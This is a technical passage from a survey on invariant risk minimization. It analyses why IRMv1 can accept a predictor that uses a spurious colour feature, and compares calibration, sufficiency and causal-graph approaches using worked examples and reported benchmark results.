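Kamath and colleagues answer the open question with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, using noise levels different from the original's. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The digit bit X₁ is a copy of Y that is flipped 10% of the time. The colour bit X₂ is a copy of Y that is flipped 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The digit is now more reliable than the colour in both environments, so one would expect this problem to be easier than the original.

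IRMv1 with an infinite penalty keeps only predictors whose slope is exactly zero in both environments, and picks the one with the lowest training risk. To find them, consider predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically, so that flipping both bits flips the sign of the prediction. With two bits, all such predictors have the form φ = uX₁ + vX₂. Write a = 0.8 for the average of X₁Y, and b for the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Then

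E[φ²] = u² + v² + 2uvab and E[φY] = ua + vb.

These have to be equal at both values of b. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2uva = v, which has two kinds of solution:

- v = 0, so the predictor ignores colour. Then u is 0 or 0.8, which gives the constant predictor and the ideal IRM solution.
- u = 1/(2a) = 0.625. Then v² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²), so v is about ±0.331.

The solution with v = +0.331 has the lowest training risk. It predicts ±0.9557 when the digit and colour agree and ±0.2943 when they disagree, and the digit determines the sign. Allowing asymmetric predictors adds solutions, but none has a lower training risk in this example.

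One can check the condition directly. With these weights, E[φ²] and E[φY] both equal 0.5 + 0.331b, which is 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second. The penalty is exactly zero. The average labels still differ, as the following table shows for images where the digit bit is +1 (the other half mirrors them):

| | Colour noise 20% | Colour noise 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images where digit and colour agree | 74% | 70% |
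| Average label when they agree (prediction 0.956) | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Average label when they disagree (prediction 0.294) | 0.385 | 0.500 |
| Contribution to E[(φ − Y)φ] when they agree | +0.0069 | +0.0182 |
| Contribution when they disagree | −0.0069 | −0.0182 |

Among images with a score of 0.294, the average label is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, so sufficiency fails. As probabilities, the digit is right 69% of the time in the first environment and 75% in the second, while the model predicts 65% in both. IRMv1 does not detect this because the model's slight overconfidence on the many images where the bits agree offsets its much larger underconfidence on the few where they disagree.

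Allowing the head to add a constant as well as rescale would not reveal the violation either, because the extra condition, E[φ − Y] = 0, holds here by symmetry.

The cost appears in a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The losses below are half the mean squared error:

| Predictor | When the bits agree; disagree | Loss at 20%; 25% colour noise | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
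| ERM | 0.938; 0.446 | 0.15; 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Ideal IRM (digit only) | 0.8; 0.8 | 0.18; 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinite penalty | 0.956; 0.294 | 0.15; 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0; 0 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictor they list has a test loss of 0.30. The ranking by test loss is the same with either value.

IRMv1 does worst of the three trained predictors because of the probabilities it assigns. Apart from the constant, every predictor in the table follows the digit and classifies 90% of images correctly in all three environments. When the bits agree in the test environment, the digit is right only half the time, but IRMv1's predictor gives it a 98% chance of being right. When the bits disagree, the digit is right 99% of the time, but the predictor gives it a 65% chance. These errors would badly mislead someone who acts on the probabilities,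 though they don't matter here if only the predicted class is needed.

Cross-entropy has the same weakness. The penalty is zero when E[(p − Y)φ] = 0 in each environment, where φ is the log-odds, p is the corresponding probability, and Y is coded as 0 or 1. Kamath and colleagues use digit noise of 5% and colour noise of 10% in one environment and 20% in the other. In IRMv1's limit, the predictor then gives log-odds of ±4.98 when the digit and colour bits agree and ±0.90 when they disagree. A predictor using the digit alone gives ±2.94 in both cases. When the bits disagree, log-odds of 0.90 correspond to a 71% probability that the label matches the digit, but the true probability is 68% in the first environment and 83% in the second.

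### Why more environments of this kind do not help

Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that each new environment would remove one degree of freedom from the set of accepted predictors, but they could not prove this for non-linear models. In the two-bit problem, environments after the second remove none. For any φ, the slope in an environment with colour noise β has the form F + βG, where F and G depend on φ but not on β. If the slope is zero at two different values of β, both F and G must be zero, so the slope is zero at every β and any further environment's condition is already met.

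Two environments are also enough for ideal IRM to identify everything that is invariant at all levels of colour noise, so the failure is not due to a lack of environment diversity. IRMv1 correctly finds the predictors that meet its condition everywhere, but that condition is too weak.

New environments can still change which accepted predictor has the lowest risk. The digit alone has a loss of 0.18 in every environment, while the colour-using solution has a loss of 0.25 − 0.165b, which is lower when the colour noise is below about 0.29. If the average colour noise over the training environments is above 0.71, the mirror-image solution, with v = −0.331, has the lowest risk instead. Among symmetric predictors, IRMv1's limit is therefore the digit alone only when this average is between 0.29 and 0.71.

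Asymmetric predictors narrow that range to between 0.325 and 0.675. At an average noise of 0.30, one such predictor outputs ±0.85 when the bits agree, 0.883 when the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, and −0.439 in the opposite case. It also satisfies the equation at every noise level, and its average loss of 0.179 is slightly below the digit predictor's 0.180. IRMv1 is sure to recover the digit predictor only if colour is, on average, a weak guide to the label in the training data, which is a demanding requirement for a method meant to cope with strong spurious features.

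The extra symmetric solutions exist only when v² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²) is positive, which requires a² > 1/2, meaning digit noise below 14.6% (or above 85.4%). Making the intended feature more reliable can therefore cause the failure. Kamath and colleagues credit the calculation of this threshold to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors. The original Colored MNIST, the best-known demonstration of IRMv1, has 25% noise, so v² is negative and IRMv1's limit happens to select the digit. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) also notes this before proposing a remedy for the other cases.

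Arjovsky and colleagues give a guarantee for linear problems with enough sufficiently different environments. It does not cover the two-bit problem, because the theorem assumes that the label noise is additive and independent of the invariant features, and flipping a bit does not fit that form.

### Between zero and infinite penalty

In practice λ is finite. Kamath and colleagues calculate the exact minimiser of the two-bit objective for a range of values and find that it moves smoothly from the ERM solution to the limit. The weight on colour rises along the way, from 0.246 to 0.331, so a stronger penalty means more reliance on the spurious feature. (Networks trained on the image version showed a milder form of the problem.)

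The penalty is also weak in this problem. At the ERM solution, the slopes in the two environments are about +0.0013 and −0.0013, so their squares sum to 0.0000035. ERM's total training loss is 0.0067 lower than that of the predictor to which IRMv1 eventually converges, so ERM has the lower IRMv1 objective until λ reaches about 1,900.

Even with a single spurious feature, reducing the penalty does not always move the model away from that feature. Take a predictor that uses only colour, φ = kX₂. In an environment where the average of X₂Y is b, its penalty is k²(k − b)², which is zero when the model ignores colour (k = 0) and when it has the best coefficient for that environment (k = b). With the original Colored MNIST values, b is 0.6 and 0.8, and ERM restricted to colour gives k = 0.7, where the total penalty is 0.010. To reach k = 0, the model would have to pass a peak of 0.033 near k = 0.37.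 A model that starts at k = 0.7 and follows the penalty downhill settles near 0.69 and still uses colour.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by expanding various penalties at small weights. In their model, a feature's coefficient is the product of two trained weights. IRMv1's penalty then has a positive fourth-order term, a negative sixth-order term and a positive eighth-order term. They predict from this that reliance on a spurious feature may not fall steadily as λ grows and may drop sharply when λ is large. IRM showed such uneven paths in their simulations.

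### Does the penalty minimise the sufficiency gap?

Creager and colleagues state in an appendix to *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that, when the representation is a single number, the IRMv1 penalty "in fact minimizes the group sufficiency gap". They measure this gap by taking the difference between the two environments' mean labels at each score and averaging it over scores. If they were right, IRMv1 would be a practical way to enforce sufficiency.

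The two-bit example is a counterexample, since its representation is a single number. The gaps below are differences in the probability of label +1:

| Predictor | IRMv1 penalty | Sufficiency gap | Penalty squared score by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0000035 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| IRMv1, infinite penalty | 0 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Ideal IRM (digit only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ERM predictor and the IRMv1 predictor in the limit of infinite λ have the same gap because both give a different score to each of the four possible inputs. The score therefore identifies both bits, and the gap doesn't depend on the scores' actual values. Raising λ from zero to infinity reduces the penalty to zero without changing the gap. The digit-only predictor has no gap and no penalty, but IRMv1 doesn't select it because its training risk is higher.

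The claim does hold when the score takes only two values, +c and −c, and the model is equally accurate on both classes, because contributions from scores of different sizes cannot then cancel. The penalty is zero only if c equals the average label at that score in every environment, or if c = 0. This case includes the colour-only classifier for which Creager and colleagues calculate a gap of 0.1 in Colored MNIST.

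Creager and colleagues' argument for a general link between the IRMv1 penalty and sufficiency concerns a different problem. To create environments for data that lack environment labels, they hold the classifier fixed and search for the division into two environments that most violates invariance. They sort the examples into bins by score, so that predictions within a bin are nearly equal and only the average label can differ between the environments. That difference is largest if all examples with label 1 go into one environment and all those with label 0 into the other. They conclude that this assignment maximises both the IRMv1 penalty and the violation of sufficiency.

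The proof changes the penalty partway through. IRMv1 adds up the errors over all examples in an environment and then squares the total. The binned formula squares the total in each bin and then adds the squares, so errors in different bins can't cancel. The last column of the table applies the binned formula to the four scores in the two-bit problem. This formula gives IRMv1's limit a worse value than it gives ERM, while the actual penalty gives IRMv1's limit a perfect value.

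Even the result about the worst assignment can fail with the actual penalty. Suppose a classifier uses only colour, is right 85% of the time on each class, and outputs the matching log-odds of ±1.73. Suppose also that the first environment contains all the examples with label 1, and the second contains the rest. In the first environment, 85% of examples have a score of +1.73 and a predicted probability that is too low by 0.15. The other 15% have a score of −1.73 and a probability that is too low by 0.85. Their contributions to the slope are −0.85 × 0.15 × 1.73 and +0.15 × 0.85 × 1.73, which cancel. The same happens in the second environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is 0 even though the sufficiency gap is 1, its maximum. Separating the examples the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong also produces a gap of 1, but with a penalty of about 2.2.

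Even where one assignment maximises both quantities, they can be zero for different predictors. If the bins were fine enough, a zero in the binned formula would mean that the score equals the average label in every bin and every environment, except possibly at a score of 0, where the weighting removes the error from the formula.

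## Methods that enforce sufficiency or calibration directly

IRMv1 fails in the two-bit example because errors at one score can offset errors at another. Checking the average label at each score separately avoids this. Other methods estimate how much the environment reveals about the label, reweight the training data, or compare the scores that each class receives in different environments. Most of these criteria rule out IRMv1's false solution, but they are harder to estimate or need extra assumptions.

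### From sufficiency to calibration and back

A score f(X) between 0 and 1 is calibrated if a fraction s of the examples with score s have label 1. Multi-environment calibration requires this in every environment:

E[Y | f(X) = s, e] = s.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proposed using calibration across domains to detect and remove spurious features. In their example, a classifier gives certain patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier probably relies on a feature whose link to illness differs between the hospitals.

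A score that is calibrated in every environment also satisfies sufficiency, because the right-hand side of the equation does not depend on e. The converse needs one extra step. Suppose f satisfies sufficiency, and let g(s) be the average label at score s, which is the same wherever s occurs. Replace each score s with g(s). By the tower property, which lets one average in two stages,

E[Y | g(f), e] = E[ E[Y | f, e] | g(f), e ] = E[ g(f) | g(f), e ] = g(f).

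One shared recalibration therefore makes the score calibrated in every environment. Wald and colleagues add that it never increases the squared error in any of them, because g(s) is the best prediction for examples with score s.

No such recalibration exists for IRMv1's false solution, because the average label at each of its scores differs between the two environments. In the two-bit example, only the score based on the digit alone and the constant score are calibrated, and minimising risk selects the digit-based one.

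Calibration shares sufficiency's loophole for inputs that reveal the environment.

### When calibration removes spurious features

Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in enough environments removes all spurious features in a linear-Gaussian model. In this model, the label is +1 or −1 with the same base rate in every environment, and the features are Gaussian given the label. The invariant features have the same class-conditional distribution in every environment, while the means and covariances of the spurious features vary across environments.

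Take a linear score s = w·x. In environment e it has mean mₑ in the positive class and −mₑ in the negative class, with variance vₑ in both. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a positive label are

prior log-odds + 2(mₑ/vₑ)s.

A calibrated score therefore needs the same ratio mₑ/vₑ in every environment.

Calibration in two environments does not always exclude a spurious feature, even when there is only one. Suppose the invariant feature has class means ±1 and variance 1 in both environments. The spurious feature has class means ±1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and ±2 and variance 3 in the second. With weights of 1.21 on the invariant feature and 0.5 on the spurious one, mₑ and vₑ are both 1.71 in the first environment and both 2.21 in the second. Their ratio is 1 in each environment, so the score gives calibrated probabilities in both. With equally common classes, its accuracy is 90%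 in the first and 93% in the second, against 84% for the invariant feature alone, so minimising risk would select it. If the spurious feature's class means later become ∓2 with variance 1, the score's accuracy drops to 56%.

A third environment removes this solution unless its mean and variance fit the same pattern. With d spurious features and more than 2d environments, any linear classifier calibrated on all of them must give the spurious features zero weight, except for a set of environments of measure zero. If each environment's spurious features have independent noise of equal variance, d + 2 generic environments are enough.

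This theorem does not guarantee that the classifier uses the invariant features, because the constant classifier is also calibrated. A second theorem, for regression, guarantees that the weights on the causal features equal their true values. It requires the average label to differ between at least two environments, which rules out a constant predictor. Both theorems assume exact distributions and linear models, and Wald and colleagues treat them as motivation for using calibration with neural networks.

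### A penalty and a post-processing step

To train for calibration, Wald and colleagues use a penalty called CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments). Let rᵢ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on example i, and let cᵢ be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. In each environment, the penalty is

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where the kernel k(r, r′) = exp(−2.5(r − r′)²) gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If k were always 1, the penalty would be the square of the average error, and errors at different confidence levels could cancel completely. With this kernel, the penalty on the exact distribution is zero only if accuracy equals confidence at every level.

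The kernel is rather wide for this purpose. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so k never falls below 0.54 and opposite errors still offset each other considerably. In the two-bit example, the penalty summed over both environments is 0.0007 for IRMv1's false solution, 0.00006 for ERM and 0 for the digit alone. CLOvE therefore excludes the false solution in the limit of a strong penalty. But ERM's total training loss is 0.049 lower than the digit predictor's, so the digit predictor has the lower objective only when the penalty's weight exceeds about 780. Computing the penalty also requires comparing every pair of examples in a batch.

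Wald and colleagues state that the CLOvE penalty is zero only for a score that is calibrated in every environment. A zero penalty guarantees that the model's confidence in its predicted class is calibrated, but the score itself may not be. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 equally often. In one environment, 80% of the examples scored 0.9 and none of those scored 0.1 have label 1. In another, the shares are 100% and 20%. The model is 90% confident and 90% accurate in both environments, so the penalty is zero, yet the average label at each score differs by 20 percentage points between them. Computing the penalty from the score and the label instead of confidence and correctness would fix this.

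Adjusting a model's outputs takes less computation than changing the model itself. Isotonic regression does this by fitting a non-decreasing function from old scores to new ones. The "naive" version fits it to the pooled data, and the "robust" version minimises the largest squared error across the training environments. Neither enforces calibration in every environment. The naive version turns IRMv1's false solution into the ERM predictor, and the robust version turns it into the best predictor for the environment with 25% colour noise. Both predictors still use the colour, though their test losses of 0.30 and 0.28 are lower than 0.38.

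### What Wald and colleagues found in 2021

On the image version of the problem where IRMv1 fails, Wald and colleagues made colour the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one. The CLOvE model with the lowest training objective had a test loss close to that of the ideal invariant classifier, while the corresponding IRMv1 model came close to the false solution. They found the original arrangement harder because the network misread digits at a rate close to the 5% label noise. On standard Colored MNIST, both methods found nearly invariant models, and IRMv1 found more of them.

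They also used calibration to choose between trained models. Across models trained with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.92 with average calibration error in the training environments and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty. The model with the best training-environment accuracy had 11% test accuracy, while the best-calibrated model had 65%. The second result required setting the minimum training accuracy below 75%, the most a digit-only model can achieve, and a designer would not normally know that limit.

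The larger experiments used WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts. For models first trained with ERM, the accuracies were:

| Task | Original | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images, worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumour tissue, unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic comments, accuracy across groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

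These gains are not all due to invariance. On toxic comments, most of the improvement came from naive recalibration, which ignores the environments and can change a binary prediction only by moving the cut-off. CLOvE retrained the top of the network on validation data not used to train the original model, and the main tables include no comparison with ordinary retraining on the same data. The tumour results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the original model and 5 for CLOvE.

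*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares several versions of IRM that had similar accuracy in new environments but different calibration. IB-IRM was the most consistently calibrated. It adds an information bottleneck, a penalty that limits how much information the representation carries.

### When ordinary training is already close to sufficient

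A special penalty is unnecessary if ERM already comes close to sufficiency. The bound that Liu and colleagues prove for the sufficiency gap, 4√(L − L*), also applies to the calibration gap. They split L − L*, the excess risk over the best predictor that sees the environment, into three parts:

1. the error from having a finite sample,
2. the error from using a model class that is too simple,
3. the average variance of E[Y | X, e] across environments, given X.

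More data reduces the first part, and a richer model class reduces the second. More data does not reduce the third, which is zero if the input reveals the environment or if P(Y | X) is the same in every environment. In either case, ERM satisfies sufficiency in the limit without any constraint.

Invariant learning mostly deals with cases where neither holds. Suppose an input has label 1 with probability 90% in one environment and 10% in another, and both environments are equally common. ERM predicts 50%. The third part is 0.16 and the sufficiency gap is 0.4, and more data does not reduce either. In the two-bit example, the third part is only 0.00025, so ERM comes close to sufficiency in training.

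Small groups need more data. For a group that makes up a fraction p of the population, the bound becomes 2√((L − L*)/p), which is 20√(L − L*) for a group of 1%. Liu and colleagues also construct problems in which the gap after n examples is at least of order 1/√(pn) for any learning algorithm.

In their experiments on census data, the gap grew when they removed features or regularised the model more strongly, as the theorem would suggest.

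### Choosing the training examples

In *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting*, Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024) try to achieve sufficiency between social groups by changing the data on which ERM trains. An inner loop trains a network on a selected subset. An outer loop evaluates that network on the full dataset with the IRMv1 objective, then adjusts each example's probability of being selected. They optimise the selection because a large network can drive the IRMv1 penalty to zero on the training data while still using spurious features.

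| Dataset | ERM: accuracy; gap | IRMv1: accuracy; gap | Reweighting: accuracy; gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 76.8%; 0.173 | 75.3%; 0.068 | 76.3%; 0.028 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.6%; 0.210 | 94.6%; 0.088 | 95.3%; 0.045 |
| Adult (income) | 83.1%; 0.160 | 82.5%; 0.032 | 82.7%; 0.036 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 65.2%; 0.276 | 64.5%; 0.078 | 64.7%; 0.068 |

Reweighting substantially reduced the gap on all four datasets with little loss of accuracy. It clearly outperformed IRMv1 on the first two, where Zhao and colleagues used larger networks, but had little or no advantage on the others. Its main drawback is the extra computation, since the inner loop retrains the network repeatedly.

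Zhao and colleagues argue that minimising the outer objective is equivalent to sufficiency. This holds for ideal IRM, but they use IRMv1, so the method does not exclude the false solution. Leaving out about 30% of the two-bit examples whose colour contradicts the label makes colour look more reliable, and ERM on the remaining data gives almost exactly the false solution. The outer objective would be lower for this selection than for one that leads to the digit predictor.

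Their gap would not detect the problem either, because it compares how often positive and negative predictions are correct in each group and ignores the predicted probabilities. In the two-bit example, ERM, IRMv1 and the digit predictor all predict the same classes, so all three have a gap of zero.

### A game between two predictors

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimates I(Y; E | Z), which is zero under environment sufficiency, by training two predictors. One takes only the features Z as input, and the other takes Z and the environment E. If both reach their lowest possible cross-entropy, the difference between their losses is I(Y; E | Z).

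A third network, the generator, chooses Z. In this work, Z is a short selection of words from a text, meant to explain the prediction. The generator minimises

L₁ + λh(L₁ − L₂),

where L₁ is the loss of the predictor without the environment, L₂ is the loss of the predictor with it, and h is an increasing convex function. The second predictor works against the generator, because lowering L₂ widens the difference.

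Chang and colleagues tested the method by adding a comma or full stop to film reviews. The punctuation predicted the reviewer's verdict in the training data but was misleading in the test data. A standard method that selects the most informative words included the punctuation in 78% of test reviews and had a test accuracy of 72%. The invariant method never selected the punctuation and had a test accuracy of 87%.

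In a less artificial test, the task was to find the words in beer reviews that explained the rating for one aspect, such as aroma. Ratings for different aspects tend to be correlated, so words about taste also predict the aroma rating. With selections of 20 words, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) against human annotations was 53 for appearance, compared with 12 and 14 for two earlier methods. For aroma the scores were closer, at 43 compared with 34 and 36.

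The criterion excludes the false solution because any representation that keeps both bits has positive conditional information. However, that information is only about 0.0012 bits, while adding the colour to the digit reduces the cross-entropy by 0.086 bits. If h(t) = t, the digit alone gives the lower objective only when λ is above about 75. Such a small amount is also hard to detect in finite data. With about 2,500 examples, a direct estimate from the frequencies would average 0.0012 bits by chance even if the colour were perfectly invariant. In larger problems, the estimate also depends on training both predictors well. If the predictor that takes the environment as input is poorly trained, the estimated difference between their losses is too small and a spurious feature can pass.

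The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also describes an information-bottleneck method that minimises the conditional mutual information I(Y; E | Φ(X)). *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) uses a different game, in which the players are the environments themselves. Its equilibria correspond to the invariant predictors, so it avoids estimating the conditional mutual information.

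### Conditioning on the label instead

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reverses the roles of score and label. IRM requires the average label at each score to match across environments. The alternative, called MRI, requires the average score for each label to match:

E[f(X) | Y = y, e] = E[f(X) | Y = y, e′].

The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[f(X)Y] be equal across environments. Estimating this takes one average per environment and needs no bins or extra networks. The constraint is also linear in f, so with a convex loss and a linear model, every local minimum is global.

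In the two-bit example, a symmetric predictor uX₁ + vX₂ has E[fY] = 0.8u + 0.6v in one environment and 0.8u + 0.5v in the other. These are equal only if v = 0, so the predictor cannot depend on colour, and minimising risk then gives u = 0.8. Asymmetric predictors also satisfy the constraint, but none has a lower risk. MRI-v1 therefore recovers the digit predictor exactly. The paper proves a more general result for linear models: if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and the averages of each spurious feature times the label are in general position, the constraint removes all spurious features.

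These results require the label and the invariant features to have the same distributions in every environment. Sufficiency does not require this, and the three-variable example violates it. For a predictor f = aX₁ + bX₂ in that example, E[fY] = σ²(a + 2b). Since σ² differs between the environments, the constraint forces a + 2b = 0, which makes E[fY] zero. The best predictor that satisfies the constraint therefore always outputs 0, although X₁ is the intended feature.

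The experiments included a version of Colored MNIST in which IRMv1 has false solutions. With an optimiser designed for constrained problems, the cross-entropy in the test environment was 0.29 for MRI-v1, 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.73 for ERM. A model trained on data where colour carried no information reached 0.24. MRI-v1's advantage over IRMv1 did not appear in accuracy, which was 90% for MRI-v1 and 91% for IRMv1. When the constraint was imposed as a simple penalty instead, IRMv1 often learned a predictor that always outputs 0.

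### Calibration through weighted data

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) expresses the condition in terms of the pooled data. Multicalibration, a concept from fairness research, requires a score to be calibrated under several weightings of the data. Weighting each example by P(e | x, y)/P(e) gives the pooled data the same distribution as environment e, so a score that is calibrated under these weights for every e is calibrated in every environment. Wu and colleagues also prove an approximate version: if the calibration error is small, no recalibration could reduce the risk much in any environment.

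MC-PseudoLabel starts from a trained model and groups the examples by score. Within each group, it fits the labels with a weighted sum of the probabilities P(e | x, y), which come from a classifier trained to recognise the environment. It then retrains the model on the fitted values and repeats the process. The method has no penalty weight to tune, but it needs an accurate environment classifier.

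The criterion excludes IRMv1's false solution, but the algorithm would not find the digit predictor if it started from ERM. ERM gives each of the four possible inputs a different score, so each group contains only one kind of input. Within a group, P(e | x, y) differs between the two labels, so a weighted sum can reproduce the labels exactly. Retraining on these labels gives the ERM predictor again. Wu and colleagues warn that a poor choice of weights can cause this kind of failure. Their convergence theorem covers Gaussian data, and their experiments cover only regression.

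Those experiments compare several of these methods on the same data. In ACSIncome, the task is to predict income and the environments are occupations. PovertyMap uses satellite images to estimate wealth in countries absent from training, and its score is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. Wu and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average performance on the training environments:

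| Method | ACSIncome error (lower is better) | PovertyMap correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| IRM | 0.466 ± 0.002 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| MRI | 0.458 ± 0.011 | 0.47 ± 0.10 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| ERM trained on the target distribution | 0.332 ± 0.001 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

On ACSIncome, all four alternatives improved on ERM, and MC-PseudoLabel closed about 40% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target distribution. On PovertyMap, only MC-PseudoLabel scored above ERM, and its lead was smaller than the reported uncertainty. CLOvE reached 0.51 on PovertyMap when Wu and colleagues chose its settings using separate validation data from outside the training distribution. They attribute the difference to CLOvE's penalty weight, whose best value depends on how the new environment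 differs from the training ones.

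## Which features satisfy the invariance condition

A method that enforced sufficiency perfectly, in every possible environment and with unlimited data, might still not return the intended features. The direct causes of the label satisfy the invariance condition, but so do many larger sets of features, and sometimes effects of the label do too. Among the representations that satisfy it, IRM selects the one with the lowest training risk, which does not always perform best in other environments.

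### Reading invariance off a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose a disease has two direct causes, smoking and asbestos exposure. Smoking also stains the fingers, and the disease makes patients cough. The environments are hospitals, which may differ in how many of their patients smoke, how many have worked with asbestos and how many take cough suppressants. We assume that smoking and asbestos lead to the disease in the same way at every hospital. This assumption is called modularity, and it means that no environment changes the equation that determines Y (here, the disease) or the distribution of the noise in it.

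A set of features satisfies the invariance condition if, once their values are known, the environment E carries no further information about Y. This can be checked by adding E to the causal graph, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between hospitals. Knowing the value of a cause of Y blocks the path from E to Y that runs through that cause. For example, smoking rates differ between hospitals and smoking affects the risk of disease, but among patients with the same smoking and asbestos history, the hospital makes no difference to that risk. Knowing the value of an effect of Y can open a path between E and Y if E also influences that effect. If one hospital hands out cough medicine, for instance, the absence of a cough is weaker evidence of health there than at most other hospitals.

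| Features | Do they pass? |
|---|---|
| Smoking and asbestos | Yes |
| Smoking, asbestos and stained fingers | Yes |
| Smoking | Only if asbestos exposure does not vary between hospitals |
| Smoking, asbestos and cough | Only if the disease leads to a cough equally often at every hospital |
| Cough | Only if, in addition, the disease is equally common at every hospital |

Stained fingers predict the disease because smokers are more likely to have them. Once smoking is known, they add no information about the disease, so including them does not break invariance.

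### The smallest invariant set

By Patel's theorem, a set of input variables passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, so the direct causes are the smallest passing set. The theorem assumes modularity and no hidden common causes, along with two conditions on the environments:

- Parent activation: if a set lacks a direct cause, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.
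- Descendant activation: the same is true of any set that includes an effect of Y.

The proof that these sets pass has two steps. First, given its direct causes, Y depends only on its own noise, and modularity keeps both the equation and the noise fixed. Second, adding a variable that is not an effect of Y changes nothing, because it carries no information about Y once the direct causes are known. The proof that all other sets fail is very short because the two conditions nearly assume the result. Patel acknowledges that the conditions do not derive diversity from any weaker assumption. They are useful for showing that some causes can be left out without parent activation, and that effects can be included without descendant activation.

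All the sets that satisfy the invariance condition give the same best prediction, because the extra variables in the larger sets add no information. All the sets therefore have the same risk, and minimising risk does not favour the smallest one.

In simulations with eight variables, three of them causes, Patel's test mostly behaved as the theorem predicts. With 1,000 samples, it accepted the set of causes and every set made up of the causes plus one variable that was not an effect. It rejected every set made up of only some of the causes, and every effect tested alone. But in two of the eight simulated models, it wrongly accepted some other set with fewer than three variables. Patel built the assumptions into the models, so the simulations check the theorem but provide little evidence about real data.

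Changing the distribution of every cause does not guarantee parent activation. If the response of Y levels off, a large change in one cause can push Y into the flat region, where the other causes no longer affect it. Patel also ran simulations in which parent activation held, held weakly or failed. The average overlap between the true causes and the variables common to all accepted sets fell from 0.41 to 0.15 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When parent activation failed, the method returned almost nothing, which is safer than returning the wrong variables.

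### Hidden factors, and intended features that are effects

Modularity fails if the label depends on a hidden factor whose distribution changes between environments. Wang and Veitch study problems of this kind in which a nuisance factor, such as lighting, affects the input but not the label. A hidden common cause links the nuisance factor to the label more strongly in some environments than in others. They want to keep the features of the input that the nuisance factor does not affect, and they prove that only three families of causal graph fit this description.

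| Structure | Their example | What stays the same | Do the wanted features satisfy sufficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded descendant | Predicting disease from medical tests that patient demographics also affect | P(Y given wanted features) | Yes, and they are the direct causes of Y |
| Anti-causal | Detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs taken under varying light | P(wanted features given Y) | Only if the base rate is the same everywhere |
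| Confounded outcome | Predicting whether readers find a product review helpful, when upbeat people write differently and rate more generously | P(wanted features) | Not in general |

The features the designer wants are the direct causes only in the first structure. In the eye-disease example, they are effects of the disease, which damages blood vessels in ways that show in the photograph. In the review example, the share of upbeat people differs between books and electronics, so reviews of equal quality have different chances of being rated helpful. The wanted features therefore do not satisfy the invariance condition, however well the method enforces it.

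### When an effect is stable

Suppose that Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise, where both noise variances are 1 in every environment and only the distribution of X₁ changes. The best prediction from the two inputs is ½X₁ + ½X₂ in every environment, with a mean squared error of 0.5. X₁ alone also satisfies the invariance condition but has an error of 1, so IRM selects both inputs. This is the better choice if X₂ remains stable in all future environments, but the training data cannot show whether it will.

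*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives downstream readouts in biology and variables measured after the outcome in economics as examples of such effects. They look for a "structural invariant set", which must satisfy sufficiency and be independent of the noise in the equation for Y. X₂ contains that noise, so it does not qualify.

Their identifiability result is for a linear Gaussian model. Y is a weighted sum of the invariant features, with weights βⱼ and a noise variance that are the same in every environment. The invariant features are independent of one another, with means μⱼ and variances σⱼ² that may change. Each spurious feature is αⱼY plus noise of variance σⱼ², possibly with contributions from the invariant features, and all of these quantities may change too. The joint distributions identify the true set if every alternative set meets the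 relevant condition:

1. If it leaves out invariant features, then Σβⱼμⱼ or Σβⱼ²σⱼ² over the missing features differs between two environments.
2. If it adds spurious features, then Σαⱼ²/σⱼ² over the added features differs between two environments.
3. If it does both, the added features do not exactly compensate for the missing ones.

The sums in the first condition are the mean and variance of what the missing features contribute to Y. They can stay constant even when every missing feature changes. For example, if two missing causes both have weight 1, and the mean of one rises by 2 while the other's falls by 2, the changes cancel.

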